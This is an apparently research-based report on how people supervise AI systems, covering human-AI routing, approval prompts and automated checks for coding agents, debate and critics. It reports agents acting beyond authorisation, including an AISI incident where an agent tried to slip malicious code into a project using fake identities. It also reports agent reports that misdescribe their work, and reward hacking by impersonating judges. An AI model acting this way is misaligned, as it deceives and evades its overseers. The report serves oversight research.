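The safety tasks should have been much easier to route. On the mixed tasks, a router beats the AI only if it is more than three times as likely to choose people when only they are right as when only the AI is right (27.9 / 8.9). On the safety tasks, it only has to be 1.2 times as likely.

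Yet Shi and colleagues found that routing cases between a person and an AI was, on average, 0.3 points less accurate than using the better of the two alone. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method, and human-model pairing. For each combination, they chose the best routing rule after seeing the test results, which makes routing look more accurate than it would be in practice.

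That average gives a small dataset as much weight as a large one. Pooled across all 3,163 held-out test items, the best routing rule raised Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%. Human raters therefore added some accuracy, but the rule captured only about one of the 12 points available.

In principle, a second AI model would have been a worse partner than people. On the same test items, a perfect router between Sonnet and Gemini would score 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for a perfect router between either model and people. The people were slightly less accurate than both models, but the two models tended to fail on the same items as each other.

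### Why confidence misses the useful cases

Routing by confidence works if people do better than the AI when the AI is unsure, but the AI may be unsure because a question is hard for everyone. GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 52% on the questions that neither people nor the AI got right, 65% on those that only people got right, and 77% or more on those it got right itself. With a low confidence threshold, people therefore receive many questions they cannot answer. Raising the threshold gives them more of the questions where they can help, but also many that the AI had right.

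The router in that study sent people only 9 of the 85 questions that they got right and the AI got wrong. GPT-5-mini's confidence on the other 76 averaged 70%. Even the best single threshold, chosen using the correct answers, would have raised accuracy to only 69.5%.

Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or rescaling the AI's confidence in its verdicts on the deception transcripts, and none was noticeably better than chance at separating correct verdicts from mistakes. This matters because the transcripts made up 19% of the test items but a third of the items that only people got right.

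People and the AI also caught different problems in these transcripts. People caught assistants that steered a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links disguised as educational resources. A router might therefore do better if it assigned cases by subject rather than by confidence.

The patterns from the earlier study did not carry over well to new tasks when Shi and colleagues wrote them into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and chose between a person and the AI. Averaged over eight datasets, this method scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be chance, and 15 points below always choosing correctly between the two. It helped on one deception dataset but did worse than the AI alone on questions about cultural knowledge.

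Some errors are hard to route to people because the AI makes them consistently. On dangerous household tasks, one router kept Sonnet's wrong answer in 39 cases that people got right, because Sonnet had given the same answer all five times. Rescaling the confidence scores does not solve this. It made confidence match accuracy fairly well across the combined datasets, but large mismatches remained within individual datasets, and a supervisor usually works on one kind of task at a time.

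### Evidence without a verdict

Assistance might still help if it made people more accurate on the cases they receive. Jain and colleagues tested this on the 280 sentences where their AI was unsure. This is a demanding test, because the AI was less accurate than the people it was supposed to help. They showed separate groups of raters different parts of its work:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
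|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

These scores are for individual raters, and the 45% is estimated from the other figures in that row. Of the nine kinds of assistance, only search results with quotations produced a statistically significant improvement overall. Two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, did not help.

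The AI's verdicts caused over-reliance because they gave raters an answer to adopt. When the AI was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts did better than all other raters. When it was wrong, they adopted its errors where they would have judged correctly alone. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the losses cancelled most of the gains.

Raters who saw only the verdict and a confidence score also did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, even though the score showed that the AI was unsure. A rater who sees a score of 60% knows that the verdict may be wrong but has no help in checking it. Warnings that the assistant could be misleading did not prevent over-reliance, and neither did a bonus for accuracy.

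A quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. The software checked that every quotation matched the text in the search results, and raters had to decide for themselves what it proved. They spent much longer on each sentence when they saw evidence than when they worked unaided, which suggests they were reading the evidence.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. AI explanations made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones, whereas passages retrieved from the document were a good compromise between speed and accuracy. But people with access to evidence do not always use it well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some relied on the chatbot to check its own claims.

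### Why the benefit faded

To combine evidence with routing, Jain and colleagues collected enough assisted ratings to take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. But they opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice.

A later round supports that suspicion. Unaided raters individually scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, and giving raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. Accuracy on the full set was 90.3% with routing to unaided people and 90.5% with routing to people who had evidence. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, scored 70.0% on the 280 sentences, significantly worse than those who worked alone.

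The evidence probably helped beginners because they could not yet search well. Experienced raters can find the same pages themselves, but a wrong verdict from the assistant can still mislead them. If this is right, training raters may help as much as giving them an assistant, and a company that tests an assistant on beginners could misjudge its effect on permanent staff.

### Help that spreads the AI's mistakes

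On questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people improved from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it had answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance.

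Another method broke tasks into parts. GPT-5-mini divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, asked a person to answer the rest, and then combined the answers. This helped with questions that required several separate facts, but it failed on all 17 deception transcripts in this test. The majority answer from unaided people had been right on nine of them.

The failure came from how the model divided the work. In one transcript, an assistant posing as a gardening tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten questions about gardening topics such as weeds, ground cover and deterring cats. None was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to say that it was.

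Shi and colleagues revised the method so that the model had to explain how each part related to the original question. On transcripts of possible sabotage by AI agents, people scored 72% with this help and 61% without it. However, Gemini, the model providing the help, also scored 72%, so people may have improved mainly by adopting its judgments.

They compared this with showing people three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. The table gives results for all 3,957 items. The perfect-router scores after assistance follow from the other figures:

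| | Three answers from Sonnet | Task broken into parts by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy overall | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| People's accuracy when the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Perfect router between people and the model | 78.0% → about 72% | 76.6% → about 71% |

Gemini's help raised overall accuracy by two points, but people who received it corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors. Correcting those errors is the main reason to consult people, and routing cannot make up for the corrections they miss. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might adopt the help without noticing this loss.

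In one example, an assistant told a user they were statistically less likely to develop an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. When the user asked about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information. All three unaided raters recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet classified the reply as honest but listed the correct interpretation as an alternative. Two of the three assisted raters still chose the wrong answer.

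In the deception dataset, when Sonnet's favoured answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer Sonnet favoured, so its explanations may have persuaded them, or they may have been prone to the same mistake.

These comparisons were not properly randomised, because the assisted and unaided answers came from separate studies with no record of random assignment. However, a group of weaker raters would probably do worse on all items, whereas the assisted groups did 7 to 12 points better when the model was right and about 15 points worse when it was wrong. This pattern looks much more like deference to the model.

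The assistants also could not search the web, although the models in the comparison could on two of the datasets. On one of these two, people's accuracy fell by 26 points when they saw Sonnet's suggestions. It might have fallen less if the assistant had been able to search. Neither follow-up tested the evidence-only assistance that had worked at Google DeepMind, so the poor results are not direct evidence against it.

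### Raters, models and authors

None of the studies tested how much experts could add. The raters were crowd workers, some of whom specialised in AI tasks, and most worked for only an hour or two. Experts would probably do better on graduate-level science, which these raters had little chance of judging correctly. In the Google DeepMind study, the correct answers were the majority verdicts of three trained fact-checkers. The study therefore shows that the AI was better than untrained raters at matching trained people, but not that it was better than people in general.

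The AI judges were also older or smaller than the best models of late 2026. Stronger judges would be harder for people to improve on, but they might also have more reliable confidence scores, which would help a router. The overall effect is therefore hard to predict.

The choice of tasks made people look more useful than they may be in everyday oversight. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70% in a trial, because a nearly perfect judge leaves little to improve. They rejected a task that involved finding hidden backdoors in code because the model already scored 95.8%, so people could add at most 4.2 points even with perfect routing.

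The three studies share authors and methods, so they are not independent tests. Rishub Jain was joint first author of the Google DeepMind study and led the other two, which share eight more authors. Jain now works at Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind researchers founded to work on human-AI complementarity and that received an initial grant of $11 million from Coefficient Giving. These researchers have reason to hope that people can add accuracy, which makes their disappointing results more credible. But a weakness in the shared methods, which include short sessions with crowd workers and routing by confidence, could affect all three studies.

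### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would randomly assign experienced raters to work unaided, with evidence only, or with the AI's verdict. The AI judge would be one of the strongest current models. The researchers would fix the rule for choosing which cases go to people, then test it on kinds of task they had not used to develop it. People should also receive some cases where the AI is confident, because if they see only the cases where it is unsure, the researchers can't learn whether people could have corrected its confident errors.

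The experiment should also include a comparison that spends the same amount of money on a second AI judge instead of people. A person who adds one point of accuracy is hard to justify if a second model adds two for less. On the safety tasks, people could add more accuracy than a second model, but that comparison assumed perfect routing, which neither human-AI teams nor pairs of AI judges have.

Researchers would need a large study to detect a small gain from adding people. If people corrected 2% of the AI's answers and spoiled 1%, for a net gain of one percentage point, the study would need about 2,350 items for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For a gain of 0.4 points, as on the mixed tasks, it would need about 6,500.

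People would clearly be adding accuracy if they beat both the AI alone and the pair of AI judges on several new kinds of task, and still did so after months of practice. If even experts with good evidence and plenty of time could not do this, there would have to be other reasons to use human raters, such as accountability or the need to consult people about their own values.

Such an experiment also needs answers more reliable than either judge's. Researchers can get them for facts that trained people can look up, or for sabotage they planted themselves. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to collect as AI improves.

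## Can people supervise software agents by approving their actions?

Approval prompts give supervisors time to decide, which drivers lack. But in the largest experiment on these prompts, people stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands. People may do better when they review fewer, more important decisions, though nobody has yet tested this properly.

### How a coding agent asks permission

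*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that plans a step, acts and observes the result in a loop. Other software turns the model's text into actions, such as running a command, and can pause for a person's approval before carrying them out.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before running most commands or changing files. To fix one failing test, it might ask to run the test, edit a file, install a package and run the test again. A long job can produce hundreds of these requests.

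In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode, an automated check on an agent's actions, the default for most individual and team customers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Reading a file needs no approval, and neither does editing one inside the project, because the developer can review the edits later. For most other actions, a second language model decides. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

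The check first makes a quick judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about any actions it flagged. In an early test on 10,000 real actions, the quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, manual approval resumes.

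### What people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not show carelessness or measure how well users spot danger, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users are willing to say no, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. That rate does not measure how well they spot danger either, because people often reject a plan when they want the work done differently. Few have such preferences about routine actions, such as listing the files in a folder.

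Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

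Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot be the main problem, and shorter sessions would not prevent most of the failures.

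### What a person adds to the check

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 that the check allowed. The other two figures follow from the totals:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If either a person or the check could block a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's. This suggests that people also found those commands less suspicious.

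The gain also required a lot of reviewing. People had to review every prompt in about 175 sessions to catch one more dangerous command, and all of those sessions contained a dangerous command, which most real sessions do not.

A designer might instead have the check pass suspicious commands to a person. If the check flags 89% of dangerous commands and a fresh person refuses 17% of those, together they stop only 15% of dangerous commands (0.89 × 0.17). A warning would surely make people more careful, but they would have to refuse every dangerous command the check flagged to stop as many as automatic blocking does. A person could, however, let through harmless commands that the check had flagged by mistake.

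Reducing the number of prompts could still make each one more effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and compares a guard that asks for approval five times with one that asks hundreds of times. The second guard gives the person more actions to review but may protect them less, because they are approving requests automatically by the time the malicious action appears.

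### Limits of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects or clearer instructions. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions, say 63, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

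The experiment has limits. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents run for longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than a developer at work to worry about a deleted database, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The experiment also measured performance only on dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

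The planted commands were "clearly dangerous", so they were an easy case for an automated check. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an earlier version of the check in April, using requests that were deliberately vague about how far the agent could go. The check missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Among the actions it examined, it missed 70% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

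Anthropic had found a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions that exceeded what its employees wanted. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of task. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, does not clearly authorise erasing its history. Vague requests are therefore likely to be especially hard for the check.

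Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and the miss rate on artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. But nobody has measured how well users do on the vague requests that the earlier version failed on. People might have an advantage because they know what they meant. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It acknowledged in its earlier article that someone who carefully reviews every action may be less protected after switching to the check.

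### Fewer and clearer requests

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven.

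Several differences could explain why this is so much higher than 13.6%. Participants saw only 18 requests, each in plain language, and more than a third were overreach, so they had reason to stay suspicious. Some approvals were also deliberate. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce their travels publicly.

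The wording and content of a prompt matter too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

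Sometimes no single action looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a careful person who sees only that request will probably approve it.

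Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers different versions of the approval prompt, with 20 people seeing each version. Half of the requests were unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
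| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect brought a further adjusted gain of 7.9 points, which could be chance (the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description.

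### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better approval prompts will not be enough, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Repeatedly approving actions encourages people to judge quickly and by habit. Over time, the loss of practice that Bainbridge described also makes them worse at recognising mistakes.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as evidence of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make further careless approvals more likely. This repeats the problem of training on approval, but here the person judging the agent also gets worse at it as training continues.

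Anthropic's experiment supports the short-term part of this argument, because people refused less often as a session went on. It did not follow them long enough to show whether they lose skill. Experience does not seem to make developers uniformly passive. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have moved their attention from individual prompts to the direction of the work.

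Besides pauses, training, rotation and practice, Mitchell and colleagues propose more specific remedies. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the agent's. Developers could group related actions for review and let software check whatever needs no human judgement. Organisations could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which is essentially what Anthropic's experiment did. They could also choose reviewers who have the expertise and do not benefit from approving, and drop productivity targets that penalise careful review.

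These remedies have drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and users may dislike tools that slow them down. Some remedies also conflict with each other. Anthropic's automated check saves people's attention, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but leaves them with even less practice at judging an agent's actions.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers gives some reason to doubt that people will adapt. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely,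 compared with 43% of the others. Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful, although heavier users may simply hear about more incidents.

### A reviewer who said no

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve a security challenge, with internet access and some of the developers' safeguards against misuse turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took actions on the live internet that nobody had authorised. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who recognised the problem and refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

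This person succeeded where most of Anthropic's testers failed, despite active deception. The job differed from the testers' in ways that Mitchell and colleagues would recognise. The maintainer was responsible for the project, had not asked for the work, and gained nothing by accepting it. The maintainer was also judging a single contribution from a stranger, rather than one of many prompts from a tool that had already been helpful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 21% of developers relied on another developer for this kind of outside review of their agents' work.

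One refusal is not enough to estimate how often reviewers would catch such an attempt. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. The maintainer also did not stop the agent from acting. AISI's security monitoring detected the activity through unusual data transfers, and staff contained it within about an hour. AISI is now tightening its limits on internet access and adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

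### Steps, plans and boundaries

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. Approving every step concentrates developers' effort on watching the agent work. The main alternative is for software to handle routine steps while people review the plan, set the limits and decide whether to allow irreversible actions.

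| What the person reviews | What this can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | A dangerous command that is recognisable by itself | Harm from a combination of steps, or a danger among many routine prompts |
| The plan | A misunderstood request or a bad approach | Actions that depart from the plan |
| Boundaries, set in advance | Any action of a forbidden kind, even when nobody is watching | Harmful actions inside the boundary |
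| Irreversible actions | Mistakes that nobody can repair later | Damage that the software wrongly treats as reversible |

Developers' priorities fit reviewing an agent's plan better than approving each step. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. When asked when agents should check in, 65% chose changes to critical or security-sensitive code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

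But a plan is an unreliable guide to what an agent will do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real coding sessions and found that agents never carried out about 28% of the steps they had planned. Developers were no more likely to have to correct the code later when agents skipped steps, so many of these omissions were probably harmless. Even so, anyone who approved one of these plans had approved steps that the agent never took.

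The agent's final report does not reliably show what it did. On average, it mentioned one action in 11, and the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in long lists of actions, while summaries could hide them. Software that compares the plan with the record of actions, and prompts the person to review important differences, would avoid relying on the agent's report or on a person reading every step.

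There is little direct evidence that people improve agents' plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used agents much weaker than today's for tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The success rate was 47% when people could only edit the plan, 53% when they could only intervene as the agent carried it out, 56% when they could do both and 54% when they could do neither, with no reliable difference overall. People repaired some faulty plans but damaged several good ones, and they often trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong.

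Setting boundaries in advance works only if people are willing to forbid actions outright. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the overreach, less than participants who had set no rules. "Never" rules always worked, but they made up only 16 of the 140 rules.

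Reviewing only irreversible actions would save the most attention. A typical session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data had 59 actions. Approving them all would take over half an hour at 33 seconds each, the median time for Hossain and colleagues' best prompt. Only 0.3% of actions, or about one every five sessions, matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. But that list is too short, because sending a confidential file is also irreversible. As in Horvitz's rule for acting or asking, software should ask about the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. It may need a file's history to identify them, as the invoice example shows.

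*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar move from approving every action to using a mixture of tools that depends on the stakes and the length of the task. The case for moving away from routine prompts is strong, because people catch so little when they review them. It is much less certain that people will catch more through other forms of oversight. The 39% rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, but not that they find the dangerous ones.

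### A trial of the alternatives

An independent team could randomly assign developers to three groups and compare them over several months of work on their own projects. The first group would approve every step. The second would rely on an automated check alone. The third would have the same check but would also review plans, set boundaries and decide on irreversible actions.

The team would plant harmful actions that could not actually run. Some should be obviously harmful commands, and others should be plans that misread the request, actions that take a vague request too far, and harmless-looking steps that add up to something forbidden. The planted actions should be rare, because people who expect a trap every hour will look harder than they normally would. The team should also measure how often each group blocked harmless actions, how much work it finished, and whether its members became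 better or worse at spotting problems.

The experiment would need about 1,500 planted actions in each group to distinguish a system that stops 89% of harmful actions from one that stops 92%. If each developer received one a week for ten weeks, each group would need somewhat more than 150 developers, because the same person's decisions tend to be similar. If the third group stopped no more harmful actions than the second, reviewing plans would not be much of a safeguard, though it could still help developers get the work they wanted.

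## Can weaker supervisors judge stronger systems with structured help?

Someone approving a coding agent's command often has little information beyond the agent's own request. Scalable oversight methods give supervisors more help, such as a second AI system that argues against the first. Several of these methods have improved the judgement of people or weaker models in experiments, but the gains are mostly modest and depend on conditions that a real supervisor may be unable to check.

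### Sandwiching

To test a method of structured help, researchers need a task that the supervisor cannot judge but someone else can. In sandwiching, the design that Bowman and colleagues used in 2022, non-experts supervise a model and researchers grade the results against experts' answers. According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a method's success is measured by how close non-experts using it come to what expert supervision would achieve.

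A useful method also has to beat accepting the model's answer. People who chatted with an assistant did so in 2022, but not in a later study, *Confirmation bias*. In that study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning a model. They would have scored 75% by accepting the answer the model gave when asked directly.

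The same paper reanalysed the 2022 data and found that, on the specialised exam questions, people who exchanged several messages with the assistant were less likely to be right than those who asked once or not at all. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy takes no skill at judging the model, and it helps less as models come to know everything their users know.

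### Debate before human judges

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and try to expose errors in each other's case. A judge picks the winner, which would receive the reward in training. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who could not have found an error alone may still recognise it once the other side points it out.

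Two recent studies tested this on people who held prior beliefs about the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds whether a claim was true, citing sources, and the judge could question them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life". The judges read three short turns from each side.

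Both studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. The table shows how often judges were right:

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate protected people from a persuasive adviser who was wrong. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one.

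However, the researchers assigned the adviser's position at random, so it was wrong in about half the sessions. A real assistant argues for its best answer and is usually right more than half the time, so it is harder to improve on. In July 2025, *Confirmation bias* reported no known published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method beat this kind of assistant. Neither debate study made that comparison.

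The final score in the 2026 study, 57.6%, is also low for questions with two options. Based on the percentages, about 92 people judged these debates, too few to show that they did better than guessing. The judges started below 50% because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate therefore corrected some misconceptions but did not make people reliable judges.

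Counting only judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate raised accuracy further, to 75%, but kept only 28% of the judgements. Accuracy also rose, from 45.8% to 65.3%, in groups whose votes were weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, so combining independent judgements seems better than seeking agreement.

### Critics and weaker AI judges

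A developer who needs millions of judgements will want an AI judge, but debate is less dependable with AI judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used a simpler arrangement in which nobody has to defend an assigned side. A strong model writes a program or solves a puzzle, and a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution and gives reasons. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct.

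Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that equally weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the benefit came from catching errors, since judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A single critique gave most of the improvement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

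In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the disagreement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

The idea of AI critics dates from work at OpenAI, where William Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Nat McAleese and colleagues showed the same for computer code in 2024. The critics also reported flaws that did not exist. The 2022 study found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether critics will keep up.

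### Training against a critic

The alignment argument is mainly about training, which can favour whatever errors a judge tends to miss. A critic that helps a judge assess a fixed set of answers might fail once a model has been trained against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

The researchers trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution and then, in a second role, a critique of it. A smaller model judged the solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of these verdicts that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the share that rejected it. The judge had no access to the correct answers and did not change during training. For comparison, the researchers also trained one solver with no critic and another using the correct answers.

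| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the weaker judge and the correct answers. Its effect later in training matters more. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps its gains is worth much more than two percentage points.

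But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it won almost every time by writing at great length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, which also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

The prompt made little difference to this behaviour. One version instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it still learned to attack them because its reward depended on getting them rejected. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge.

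A further experiment bears on the assumption that truth has an advantage in debate. The researchers used the correct answers to train the critic both to classify solutions and to lead the judge to the right verdict. The critic learned to classify accurately but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. A system can therefore identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince a weaker judge. This might be a bigger problem in open-ended work, where the judge has no definite answer to calculate.

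### Breaking a task into parts

Another approach is to divide a task until a person can judge each part. Christiano and colleagues proposed "iterated amplification" in 2018. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises it as combining answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question. The newly trained model can then help answer the subquestions of an even harder question.

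Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues also proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to evaluation. Suppose people cannot judge a 300-page engineering report on their own. Developers first train assistants on tasks people can judge, such as checking calculations or comparing a claim with its source. People then rate reports with these assistants' help, and developers use the ratings to train a new evaluator, which helps people judge harder work.

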